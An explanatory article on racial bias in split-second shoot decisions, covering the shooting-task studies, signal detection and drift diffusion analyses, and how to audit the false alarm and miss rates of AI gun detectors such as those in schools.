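# Bias and Error in Rapid Threat Judgments: The Human Evidence and How to Audit AI Systems

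## What a rapid threat judgment is and how it goes wrong

A rapid threat judgment is a decision about whether a person or object is dangerous, made within about a second and on incomplete evidence. Police officers and soldiers make these judgments, and so does software that searches camera footage for guns. Psychologists built the first laboratory version of the police officer's decision after four New York officers killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, in the Bronx on February 4, 1999.

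The officers were in plain clothes and an unmarked car. They testified at trial that they stopped because Diallo seemed to be peering into the street and then retreating into the vestibule of a building. They said he refused a command to show his hands and raised an object, that Officer Sean Carroll shouted "Gun!", and that a second officer tripped and fell backward as if he had been shot. All four fired, and 19 of their 41 shots hit Diallo. The object was his wallet. In February 2000 a jury acquitted the officers of every charge, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *4 White Officers Are Acquitted in Death of Diallo*.

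The prosecution disputed that this was a rapid judgment. Assistant District Attorney Eric Warner told the jury that the officers "had plenty of time" and had prejudged Diallo from the moment they saw him. His objection has some merit even if the verdict was right, because the quick decision to fire followed slower ones, including the decision to treat a man in a doorway as suspicious.

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues asked about the case, "Would the police have responded differently if Diallo had been White?" They conceded that nobody could answer this for Diallo himself. But researchers can put many people through many similar decisions and vary the race of the man they see. Correll and colleagues did this with a simple video game, the shooting task, in which players see pictures of men holding either a gun or something harmless and press "shoot" or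 "don't shoot". Police Chief Magazine's *Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot?* describes the paper as partly a reaction to Diallo's death.

### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no judgment about a threat can end in four ways.

| | Judge decides "threat" | Judge decides "no threat" |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless person or object** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the judge calls threats, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge calls threats, the kind of error that led to Diallo's death.

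A false alarm harms the person being judged, sometimes fatally, while a miss endangers the officer and any bystanders. *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* describes the same problem for soldiers who must tell an insurgent from a friend, where a mistake in either direction can kill the soldiers themselves or someone else. A human judge in danger therefore has a personal reason to fear misses more than false alarms. Software faces no such danger, so the people who build or buy it have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss.

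Correll and colleagues built a weak version of the officer's incentives into their game. A hit earned 10 points and a correct rejection earned 5, while a false alarm lost 20 and a miss lost 40. If a player thinks the chance of a gun is p, shooting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) points on average, and holding fire is worth 5(1 − p) − 40p. The two are equal when p is one third. A player who cares only about points should therefore shoot whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three, even if the man is probably unarmed. This will lead him to make false alarms that are not caused by poor eyesight.

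### Discriminability and criterion

An error rate alone cannot show whether the judge had trouble telling threats from non-threats or readily said "threat". Signal detection theory, a framework for understanding decisions under uncertainty (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), distinguishes between the two.

The theory assumes that every case gives the judge some impression of threat, weak or strong. Armed men seem more threatening on average, but an unarmed man who reaches quickly for a wallet in the dark may look more dangerous than an armed man standing still. Plotted by strength, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless cases and one for real threats. The judge sets a cutoff and calls every case above it a threat.

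Discriminability, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves: how well the judge tells threats from non-threats, wherever the judge draws the line. The criterion, c, is the position of that line relative to the point where the curves cross. At zero the judge leans neither way. A negative value means that the judge needs less apparent threat before saying "threat". Both measures come from the same two rates:

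d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations between the mean of a normal curve (the standard bell shape) and the point that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. It is negative when that point is below the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. About 16 percent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation below it, so z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

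*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a judge with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, so discriminability (d′) is 2.00 and the criterion (c) is −0.50. A more cautious judge with a hit rate of 0.6915 and a false alarm rate of 0.0668 would have z values of 0.50 and −1.50, giving the same d′ but a c of +0.50. If each judge faced 1,000 armed and 1,000 unarmed men, the first would shoot about 309 unarmed men and miss about 67 armed ones, while the second would shoot about 67 unarmed men and miss about 309 armed ones. Both would be right about 81 percent of the time, so a report that gave only accuracy would not show the difference between them.

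Confusing the two causes leads people to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes, and the remedies based on this finding would not work if their discriminability had declined instead. The same applies to a police force or a software company. Better cameras may help a detector that cannot tell a phone from a pistol, but if the alert threshold is too low, the remedy is to raise it.

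The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. Testing it requires the judge to give graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved, so a small difference in d′ between two groups may only reflect a difference in criterion.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 causes another problem, because z is then infinite. Researchers correct for this in several ways, and the choice matters when there are few trials. If a player sees 20 unarmed men and shoots none of them, one common correction replaces the zero with 0.5/20, which gives a z of −1.96. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, a study that applied both formulas to a shooting task, uses 1/21 instead, which gives −1.67. That choice alone changes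 d′ by about 0.3. The same study also found that d′ and c were strongly related across its participants, so the two measures are not always as separate in practice as the theory suggests.

The term "sensitivity" can also mislead. Psychologists, including Stanislaw and Todorov, often use it for d′, while engineers often use it for the hit rate. A detector can reach a 100 percent hit rate by flagging everything, so a vendor who advertises high sensitivity in the engineers' sense has made no claim about false alarms.

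### Base rate, precision and disparate error

The base rate is the share of judged cases that are real threats. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, so it can range from nearly 100% to nearly zero even if the hit rate and the false alarm rate stay fixed.

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common guns are among the people it screens. A hypothetical detector catches 95 percent of guns and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of unarmed people. In a laboratory test where half of 1,000 men are armed, it produces 475 hits and 5 false alarms, a precision of 99 percent. On a school camera where 10 of every 100,000 people who pass are carrying a gun, the same error rates produce 9 or 10 hits and about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 people, a precision below 1 percent.

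People confuse these quantities in real disputes. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that looks for guns in footage from school security cameras. Students who sued it in November 2026 allege that more than 99 percent of its alerts in Baltimore County, Maryland, were false positives. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, points out that the state inspector's finding behind this claim was narrower: fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school district required police notification, and some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if the students' figure were right, it would describe precision. The false alarm rate could still be tiny, because it also takes into account all the harmless objects in the footage that didn't trigger an alert.

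Disparate error means a false alarm rate or a miss rate that differs between groups of people. It is close to "disparate mistreatment", which Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) define by misclassification rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. It differs from a gap in how often a system flags each group. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) presents both measures. A system may flag equal shares of two groups and still wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless members of one group.

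Error rates can differ between groups because the judge applies a different criterion to each group or is better at telling threats from non-threats in one of them. A lower criterion for one group will produce more false alarms about its members and fewer misses. If the judge is worse at recognizing threats within a group, perhaps because the camera handles darker clothing or skin badly, both kinds of error may increase. An auditor needs the false-alarm and miss rates for each group to distinguish these causes.

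Unequal error rates are also a different thing from unequal numbers of people harmed. Roughly:

people harmed by false alarms = harmless people judged × false alarm rate × share of false alarms that end in harm

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 harmless people from group A and 10,000 from group B, with false alarm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.2 percent. It raises 50 false alarms about group A and only 20 about group B, even though a member of group B is twice as likely to set one off each time he walks past. If a district installs cameras only in schools where most students belong to group B, that group will suffer most of the false alarms even when the software has the same false alarm rate for both groups, and retraining the software will not change that. The harm from each false alarm can also differ if the people who respond treat one group more roughly.

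The question about Diallo was whether the police would have been as likely to shoot a White man who made the same movement in the same doorway. This is separate from how many unarmed Black men the police shoot, which depends partly on how many they stop.

### What an AI system may do in a threat judgment

An AI system can decide, advise or veto. Its errors have different consequences in each role, and some of these roles are much further along in use than others.

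A deciding system acts on its own judgment, and such systems are in use against objects. The Phalanx gun on warships, for example, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. It is harder to establish whether any armed force has let a machine make the same decision about people, partly because, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A system that only gives advice is also effectively deciding if nobody has time to check that advice. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

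An advising system raises an alert and leaves the action to people. This is the most common civilian role. Omnilert's software flags a possible gun, the company's staff review the image, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. According to Matthews, the company says its software is used in more than 600 schools across 50 districts. Radiologists adopted a similar process decades ago, after researchers found that some of their disagreements came from using different criteria for calling an X-ray positive. They learned to read every X-ray with a lenient criterion first, then re-examine the positives with a strict one.

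A second look at a rapid threat judgment works only if it determines what happens next. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police detained students over a bag of chips after reviewers had canceled the alert.

Advisory systems of this kind have had successes and failures. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where one identified six real firearms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off a detector it was helping to train because the system kept mistaking everyday items for guns. A lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's system missed the handgun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, though no court has established this. These cases are a poor sample because the news covers false alarms that bring armed police, but nobody records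 a gun that a camera misses and that stays in a backpack.

A vetoing system can block an action that a person has chosen, such as firing a weapon. It can prevent a false alarm from causing a death, but it can also stop an officer from firing at someone who is about to kill. For firearms, such a system has only been proposed. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) describe an AI that locks a gun when it can prove that firing would be unethical. They ran two simulations, which they call simple. In one, the program locked an attacker's rifle; in the other, it let police shoot the attacker to save lives. On a laptop, the proofs took less than a second and three seconds, respectively.

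Three seconds is a long time for an officer facing a gunman. The larger problem is that the program reasoned from formal statements about who intended what, and an officer confronting someone in a dark doorway doesn't know those facts. Bringsjord and colleagues list knowledge of the human's intentions as a requirement for such a system, but their simulations do not show how a machine would acquire it.

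Military proposals involve an easier visual task, which is recognizing protected symbols such as the Red Cross. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) suggests that image recognition could avert attacks by spotting these symbols, and it shows a standard algorithm identifying the markings on a mobile hospital's tents and trucks. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) describes hypothetical drones that, on detecting a protective emblem, would either request confirmation from their operator or not release the weapon. Emblems are designed to be recognized, but a man holding a wallet carries no such mark, so a system that could veto a police officer's shot would have to judge him on the same poor evidence that the officer has.

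## What the shooting task found

The shooting task grew out of an experiment that the psychologist Keith Payne published in 2001. In his weapon identification task, a Black or White man's face appeared on a screen, followed a fifth of a second later by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. Participants had to ignore the face and identify the object. Each person did 192 trials, plus 48 for practice. Payne set no deadline for answers in his first study and gave participants half a second in his second.

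Correll and colleagues recount that people identified guns faster after seeing a Black face and tools faster after a White one. With the half-second deadline, people also misidentified tools more often after a Black face, but the face's race did not affect their accuracy with guns. Laukenmann writes in a doctoral dissertation on the effect that later researchers have reliably replicated it.

Payne also wanted to know how race affects people when they fail to control their answer. He used a calculation called process dissociation, which Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, apply to the shooting task as well. A controlled process succeeds with probability C, and the person then always answers correctly. When it fails, the person answers "gun" with probability A, whatever the object is. This gives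 two equations:

hit rate = C + (1 − C) × A

false alarm rate = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second from the first gives C, and A can then be calculated from either. If A is higher for Black faces than for White ones, race is influencing the answer when control fails. Payne called A "automatic", but Laukenmann and Calanchini caution that it can also reflect guessing or a preference for one hand. They do not assume the underlying process is fast or unconscious.

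### The design of the game

Payne's participants only had to name an object. Correll and colleagues built their game around the decision a police officer faces when he sees a man and the object in his hand at the same moment and has to act. They photographed 20 young men, 10 Black and 10 White, recruited on college campuses. Each man appears four times, twice with a gun (a silver revolver or a black pistol) and twice with something harmless (a silver can, a silver camera, a black cell phone or a black wallet). That makes 80 trials, 20 for each combination of race and object type (gun or harmless).

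A trial begins with one to four empty scenes, such as a park, a train station or a hotel entrance, each lasting between half a second and a second. A man then appears in the last scene, and the player presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". Players lose the most points for failing to shoot an armed man, and they lose 10 points for answering too late.

The right answer depends only on the object, so a player who ignored race could get a perfect score. Each man appears both armed and unarmed, so players can't tell from his face what he is holding. But no man can appear as both Black and White. If the ten Black models happened to have bulkier clothes or harsher expressions, the game would show a racial difference that race did not cause. The researchers balanced the poses and objects and chose the backgrounds at random, which removes some of these differences but not all, and ten men per group is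 a small number.

The four studies used the same basic game. The table gives the average time that players took to respond correctly, in milliseconds.

| Study and players | Response window | Armed Black / White | Unarmed Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 40 students | 850 | 544 / 554 | 634 / 623 |
| 2: 39 students | 630 | 451 / 449 | 523 / 513 |
| 3: 45 students | 850 | 539 / 550 | 620 / 607 |
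| 4: 21 White adults | 850 | 578 / 590 | 665 / 652 |
| 4: 25 Black adults | 850 | 567 / 578 | 659 / 645 |

In Study 1, players shot armed Black men 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men. They took 11 milliseconds longer to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. The differences were small, but they recurred in every group that had 850 milliseconds to respond.

Players in Study 1 made errors on about 4 percent of trials. They made more false alarms than misses, and this imbalance was larger for Black targets, but neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate differed significantly by the target's race. The researchers had told players to pay attention to the faces, but in a memory test afterward, players did no better than chance at recognizing the Black men they had seen. Race therefore affected their decisions even though they remembered little about the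 individuals.

### Errors under a shorter deadline

Study 2 tested whether race changes who gets shot, which a ten-millisecond delay does not show. The researchers cut the response window to 630 milliseconds to force more errors. They also started each player with $14, made every point worth a cent, and raised the penalty for a late answer to 50 points. Forty-four students took part, but the researchers excluded five from the analysis for answering late more than ten times.

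The racial difference shifted from response times to errors. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that this often happens when participants have little time to respond. The paper analyzes the task with a drift diffusion model, which treats a choice as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

Correll and colleagues report the average number of errors per 20 trials, which is enough to calculate d′ and c.

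| | Black targets | White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men missed, per 20 | 1.48 | 2.46 |
| Unarmed men shot, per 20 | 3.29 | 2.40 |
| Hit rate | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| False alarm rate | 0.165 | 0.120 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.447 | 1.160 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.976 | −1.175 |
| d′ from these rates | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| d′ as published | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| c from these rates | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| c as published | −0.24 | 0.03 |

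For Black targets, d′ is 1.447 − (−0.976) = 2.42, and c is −½(1.447 − 0.976) = −0.24. The published values differ slightly because the researchers calculated d′ and c for each player and then averaged them, whereas the error rates in the table were averaged across players first. The order matters because z is not a straight-line function of the rate. When the rates are averaged first, d′ differs by 0.09 between the two races, but the difference nearly disappears when d′ is calculated for each player first.

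Players made more false alarms but fewer misses with Black targets than with White ones, which suggests a lower criterion rather than poorer discriminability. If d′ is 2.48 for both groups and only the criterion differs, at 0.03 for White targets and −0.24 for Black targets, signal detection theory predicts false alarm rates of 10 and 16 percent and miss rates of 11 and 7 percent, respectively. The observed rates were 12 and 16 percent for false alarms and 12 and 7 percent for misses.

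Payne's equations lead to the same conclusion. Applied to the rates in the table, they give a C of 0.76 for both races, and an A of 0.69 for Black targets and 0.49 for White ones. This means that when control failed, players shot about seven in ten of the Black men and half of the White men.

The game's payoffs complicate any judgment about which criterion was wrong, because they reward leaning toward "shoot". With half the men armed and a d′ of 2.48, the criterion that earns the most points is about −0.28. Players were close to this for Black targets and too cautious for White ones. The error rates imply that they earned about 3.6 points per Black target and 2.9 per White target. One could therefore describe the bias as excessive caution about shooting White men, though players were still more likely to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White man. The researchers chose the payoffs,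 so the game cannot show which criterion would be right in a real encounter.

It is also unclear what a lower criterion means psychologically. A player might be 75 percent sure that he sees a gun whoever is holding it, but need only 60 percent certainty to shoot a Black man and 80 percent to shoot a White man. Or he might need the same certainty for both, but see the same dark shape as more gun-like in a Black man's hand. In the second case, both bell curves for Black targets move toward "threat" while the cutoff stays the same, which produces the same error rates. Correll and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because Payne's participants showed a similar bias when they only had to name an object. They acknowledged that they could not use signal detection theory to distinguish between the two.

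The pictures are the weakest part of Study 2. Six of the 80 caused far more errors than the rest. More than 90 percent of players shot one unarmed Black man, and more than a third made the wrong choice for each of the other five, one armed Black man and four unarmed White men. In one picture, a stripe on the man's shorts looked like a gun because of the position of his arm. The researchers dropped all six pictures from their main analysis, then repeated it with all 80. The only result that changed was the racial difference in false alarms, which was no longer significant.

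Dropping these pictures was reasonable, since a misleading stripe has nothing to do with race. But the best-known claim about the task, that players shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, then depended in this study on which pictures the researchers counted. If 90 percent of players get one picture wrong, that picture alone adds 4.5 percentage points to a false alarm rate based on 20 pictures, about as much as the whole racial gap in the table. The finding that players failed to shoot armed White men more often than armed Black men did not depend on the exclusions.

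### Knowledge of a stereotype, or prejudice

Study 3 tested possible reasons why some players were more biased than others. After 45 students had played the 850-millisecond version, an experimenter gave them what he described as a separate questionnaire. The students answered questions that measured prejudice against Black people and estimated what percentage of Black and White people were dangerous, violent or aggressive. They then estimated how most White Americans would answer the same questions, which measured their knowledge of the cultural stereotype, whether or not they agreed with it.

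Bias in response times correlated with knowledge of the stereotype at 0.37, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one. Its correlations with prejudice (0.14) and with the students' own belief in the stereotype (0.05) were not significant. Knowledge of the stereotype still predicted bias after the researchers adjusted for measured prejudice and motivation to hide it. They made this adjustment because students might have been attributing their own prejudices to "most White Americans".

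This is decent evidence that knowing the stereotype matters, but weak evidence that prejudice does not. With 45 people, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.09 to 0.60 for knowledge and from about −0.16 to 0.42 for prejudice, so the two correlations could easily be the same. The measure of personal belief was even worse. Students rated Black people as only 1.4 percentage points more dangerous than White people on average, with little variation between students, and their answers to the three questions were not very consistent.

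If knowing the stereotype is enough to produce the bias, Black players should show it too, because they also know the stereotype. In Study 4, Correll and colleagues paid adults $5 to play on laptops at bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver. The two gaps in response time added up to 25 milliseconds for White players and the same for Black players. The error results were less clear. Black players shot slightly more unarmed White men than unarmed Black men, 1.64 versus 1.44 per 20, but errors were rare and the difference between Black and White players was not significant. The sample of 46 people was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers asked other laboratories to repeat the study before anyone generalized from it.

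Their explanation draws on the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because reading is so practiced that the word interferes with the answer. On this account, players categorize a man by race faster than they identify the object in his hand, and the association between Black men and violence interferes with "don't shoot". This might explain an odd result from Study 3, in which students who had more contact with Black people were more biased (a correlation of 0.38). More contact may have made them quicker to notice race. Similarly, Payne and two colleagues found that telling people to avoid using race in the weapon identification task increased its automatic influence, as did telling them to use it.

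A few minutes of the shooting task probably can't measure how biased a particular person is, although the findings above assume it can. Laukenmann and Calanchini gave 372 people the weapon identification task, the shooting task and the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. They used the same pictures, deadlines and numbers of trials across the tasks wherever they could. People's bias scores on the weapon identification and shooting tasks were only moderately correlated, and neither correlated with their scores on the Implicit Association Test. A task that shows bias in a group on average can still be a poor way to identify which members are biased.

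Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 445 people in Germany, a much larger sample than Study 3's, using Arab and White targets. Bias in the shooting task was largely unrelated to participants' motivation to suppress prejudice, their support for social hierarchy or their contact with Arab people. This result fits the view that personal attitudes matter little, but an unreliable bias score would produce the same result. The result also doesn't support the idea that contact increases bias.

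### Forty-two studies together

Mekawi and Bresin, psychologists at the University of Illinois, pooled 42 shooting-task studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). They reported an average racial difference on three of the five measures they examined. The effect sizes below are differences between Black and White targets, divided by the average standard deviation.

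| Measure | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot an armed man | −0.13 (faster for Black targets) | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Time to decide not to shoot an unarmed man | 0.11 (slower for Black targets) | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Criterion | −0.19 (lower for Black targets) | −0.37 to −0.01 |

The two differences in response time are small and fairly certain. The criterion effect is somewhat larger but much less certain, since its interval nearly reaches zero. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* lists neither of the remaining measures, false alarms and discriminability, among the consistent effects.

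These averages are well below the original results. On the same scale, the criterion effect in Study 2 was about −0.89, more than four times the average. If players vary as much as they did in Study 2, the average effect is a shift of about 0.06 in c. With a d′ of 2.48, that shift would add roughly one false alarm per hundred unarmed men. But the average includes studies with longer deadlines, where the bias tends to appear in response times, so Study 2 may not have exaggerated the effect under its own conditions.

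The small size of the shift also helps to explain why the average false alarm rate did not reliably differ by race, even though a lower criterion with the same discriminability should produce more false alarms. One extra error in a hundred is hard to detect when each player sees only 20 unarmed men of each race. When Mekawi told NPR Illinois (2015) that people were "more trigger-happy when shooting black targets", she was describing the criterion, but a listener could easily have thought she meant that they shot more unarmed Black men.

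False alarms did depend on where a study took place. In states with permissive gun laws, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men and set a lower criterion for Black targets. Mekawi and Bresin speculated that people there may be more willing to use guns against criminals, whom they imagine to be members of minorities. But these states differ from others in many ways, so gun laws may not explain the difference. The analysis also found that people who endorsed racial stereotypes were more biased in their response times. This relationship was very small, which may be why Study 3 missed it.

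### A larger sample and other groups

*Pulling away from the trigger* (2024) reports no significant racial difference in false alarms in the original game. Its 521 participants, mostly students at two American universities, played 100 trials with the 630-millisecond window and the original payoffs. They shot about 16 percent of unarmed men. Among armed men, they shot 87 percent of those who were Black and 83 percent of those who were White.

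The criterion shifted slightly in the usual direction, with an average c of −0.04 for Black targets and 0.03 for White ones, but discriminability also differed, with a d′ of 2.22 for Black targets and 1.99 for White ones. Both measures are calculated from the hit rate, so both change when players miss fewer armed men in one group and their false alarm rate stays the same. Players may have been better at seeing guns in Black men's hands, or the guns may have been easier to see in those pictures. An earlier experiment by Greenwald and colleagues, in 2003, found the opposite, that people had more trouble telling weapons from harmless objects when Black men held them. The direction of the criterion shift has been more consistent than any difference in discriminability.

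Participants in this study answered questions about prejudice before they played, which may have hidden a racial difference in false alarms. *Pulling away from the trigger* suggests that the questions made them more careful with unarmed men. Two-thirds of the participants had also just written about their purpose in life or their most important value. The writing cut false alarms from 17 to 15 percent, with no evidence that the benefit depended on the target's race. Even so, the sample was more than ten times as large as the one in Study 2, and the racial gap again appeared most clearly in misses.

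In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues added Latino and Asian men to the game. Students were quicker to shoot armed Black men than other armed men, and quicker to choose "don't shoot" for unarmed men of the other three groups than for unarmed Black men. Police officers showed the same bias, and their response times were also biased against Latino men relative to White and Asian men, and against White men relative to Asian men. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Racial 'hierarchy of bias' drives decision to shoot armed, unarmed suspects* presented these results as a ranking of whom students and officers were most likely to shoot, but the paper's summary supports the full ranking only for officers' response times.

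In 2008, Christian Unkelbach, Joseph Forgas and Thomas Denson reported that players were also more inclined to shoot at people wearing Muslim headgear. According to Laukenmann and Calanchini, this version of the game shows a face with an object to its left or right instead of a man in a street. That makes it less like a police encounter, but an experimenter can add a turban to a face and change nothing else. Differences between the people shown therefore need not affect the result, as they can in comparisons of race.

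The German study by Stelter and colleagues found bias against Arab men in a game that used full-body photographs and gave players 850 milliseconds to respond. Players responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed man was Arab than when he was White. For unarmed men, neither errors nor response times differed significantly. The 208 police officers were no more or less biased in the game than the 237 civilians.

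The researchers concluded that the bias was not confined to a few people, because the scores formed something close to a bell curve. That inference is shaky, since random error in a short test would produce a bell curve anyway. The criterion (c), which measures players' leaning toward or against shooting, is more informative. It was close to zero when the man was Arab, meaning players had no leaning either way, but above zero when he was White, meaning they needed more evidence of a gun before they would shoot.

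## How deadlines, training and prior information change the errors

Racial bias in the shooting task tends to appear in players' speed when they have 850 milliseconds to respond, and in their errors when they have 630. The original 2002 studies found this pattern, and *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* examines it in four more data sets from 318 White students.

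When 56 students had 850 milliseconds to respond, they shot armed Black men faster than armed White men and took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. However, they shot unarmed Black men less often than unarmed White men. Another 108 students had 630 milliseconds. They shot 31 percent of unarmed Black men and 28 percent of unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 22 percent of armed Black men and 24 percent of armed White men. Their response times showed no significant racial bias.

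The drift diffusion model can explain both the bias in speed and the bias in errors with a single cause. If the two had different causes, a study that found only a bias in speed would be a poor guide to who gets shot.

### How the drift diffusion model works

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries, an upper one for "shoot" and a lower one for "don't shoot".

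1. The total begins at the start point. A value of 0.5 is halfway between the boundaries. A higher value means that the player leans toward shooting before he has examined the object.
2. The player takes in one piece of evidence after another, and each moves the total up or down. The drift rate is the average movement per second. Guns usually move the total up and harmless objects move it down, and clear evidence moves it faster than weak evidence.
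3. The player decides when the total reaches a boundary. The distance between the boundaries, or threshold separation, is a measure of his caution. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first, and he makes an error.
4. Seeing the picture and pressing the button also take time. The model adds this non-decision time to the time that the total took to reach a boundary.

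Researchers estimate all four quantities from the players' choices and the full spread of their response times. If the total starts halfway between boundaries a distance *a* apart, and drifts toward the correct one at rate *v*, then:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*va*))

average decision time in seconds = (*a* ÷ 2*v*) × (1 − 2 × error rate)

Suppose the evidence drifts toward "don't shoot" at a rate of 2.5 for an unarmed White man and 2.3 for an unarmed Black man. With a separation of 1.36, *va* for the White man is 3.4. Because e^3.4 is about 30, players shoot him 1 time in 31, or 3.2 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a tighter deadline.

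| Condition | Separation | Drift, White / Black | False alarm rate, White / Black | Decision time, White / Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose deadline | 1.36 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 3.2% / 4.2% | 254 / 271 ms |
| Tight deadline, same evidence | 1.00 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 7.6% / 9.1% | 170 / 178 ms |
| Tight deadline, weaker evidence | 1.00 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 16.8% / 19.8% | 208 / 216 ms |

The drift rates are invented, but the separations are close to the real estimates: 1.36 for the study with an 850-millisecond window, 1.10 for the one with 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 for the two with 630. In the same data, shorter windows also weakened the drift rate by about 0.9 on average, which the last row takes into account.

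The racial difference in drift is 0.2 in every row. Under the loose deadline, it produces a time gap of about 17 milliseconds and a false alarm gap of only one percentage point, which a small study would probably not detect. In the last row, the time gap is half as large and the false alarm gap is three times as large. When the boundaries are far apart, weak evidence usually still leads to the right decision but takes longer. A little noise can push the total over the wrong boundary when they are close together.

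The real estimates are less clear than this example. Race affected the drift rate for guns in the first two studies, for harmless objects in the third, and for both in the fourth. Across all four, the difference by race was 0.19 for armed men (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.39) and 0.13 for unarmed men (−0.05 to 0.32). The second interval includes zero, so the evidence that race changes how people process unarmed men, the ones at risk from false alarms, is not firm. *Examining Racial Bias in Evidence Accumulation* (Carrillo, 2024) found no significant effect of race on evidence accumulation in two studies of how people search for objects.

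### What d′ and c cannot detect

Signal detection theory uses only people's choices, so it cannot detect a bias that affects only their speed. In the 850-millisecond study, the criterion was no lower for Black targets than for White ones. But a drift diffusion model, which also uses response times, showed a large racial difference (0.62) in the drift rate for guns.

The criterion, c, also combines two kinds of bias that response times can separate. A player who leans toward "shoot" from the start will make his false alarms quickly, because his running total of evidence begins near the "shoot" boundary. Another player may have no such leaning but get weak evidence from harmless objects, and his false alarms will take about as long as his correct decisions. Both players could have the same c. In the four data sets, the starting point was no higher for Black targets overall, so the students'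 bias seems to have come from the evidence they gathered after the man appeared.

A third problem is that an auditor who calculated only d′ and c could mistake the effect of poor images for caution. When 38 students saw blurred objects on half of their trials, blurring raised misses from 9 to 13 percent but lowered false alarms from 12 to 10 percent. A signal detection analysis showed a higher criterion (c), as if the students had become reluctant to shoot, and no credible change in d′. The drift diffusion model instead attributed the change to weaker evidence from the blurred guns.

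The drift rate reflects more than perception, though. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) reports an experiment in which 102 students played under two sets of payoffs. The students shot 39 percent of unarmed men when the points favored shooting, compared with 21 percent when the points discouraged it. Their start point rose from 0.497 to 0.535, as the researchers expected. But the drift rates also moved toward "shoot", by 1.08 for guns and 0.68 for harmless objects. Points cannot make a gun easier to see, so a racial difference in drift does not prove that players see harmless objects as more gun-like in a Black man's hand. They may instead count the same ambiguous shape as evidence for shooting. Neither the 2002 studies nor the newer model has settled this question.

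### Police officers and practice

Students have no training in deciding whether to shoot. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues gave the game to 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 people recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices. One of the researchers was a Denver police commander. Players had 850 milliseconds to respond. The speed bias in the table is the sum of the racial gaps in response time for armed and unarmed men.

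| | Officers from 14 states | Denver officers | Denver residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bias | 21 ms | 28 ms | 24 ms |
| c, Black / White targets | 0.01 / 0.01 | −0.03 / 0.01 | −0.09 / −0.03 |
| d′, Black / White targets | 3.42 / 3.43 | 3.54 / 3.50 | 3.12 / 3.24 |

All three groups showed clear racial bias in speed, and the size of that bias did not differ significantly between officers and residents. Only the residents set a significantly lower criterion for Black targets. Officers were also better than residents at telling guns from harmless objects.

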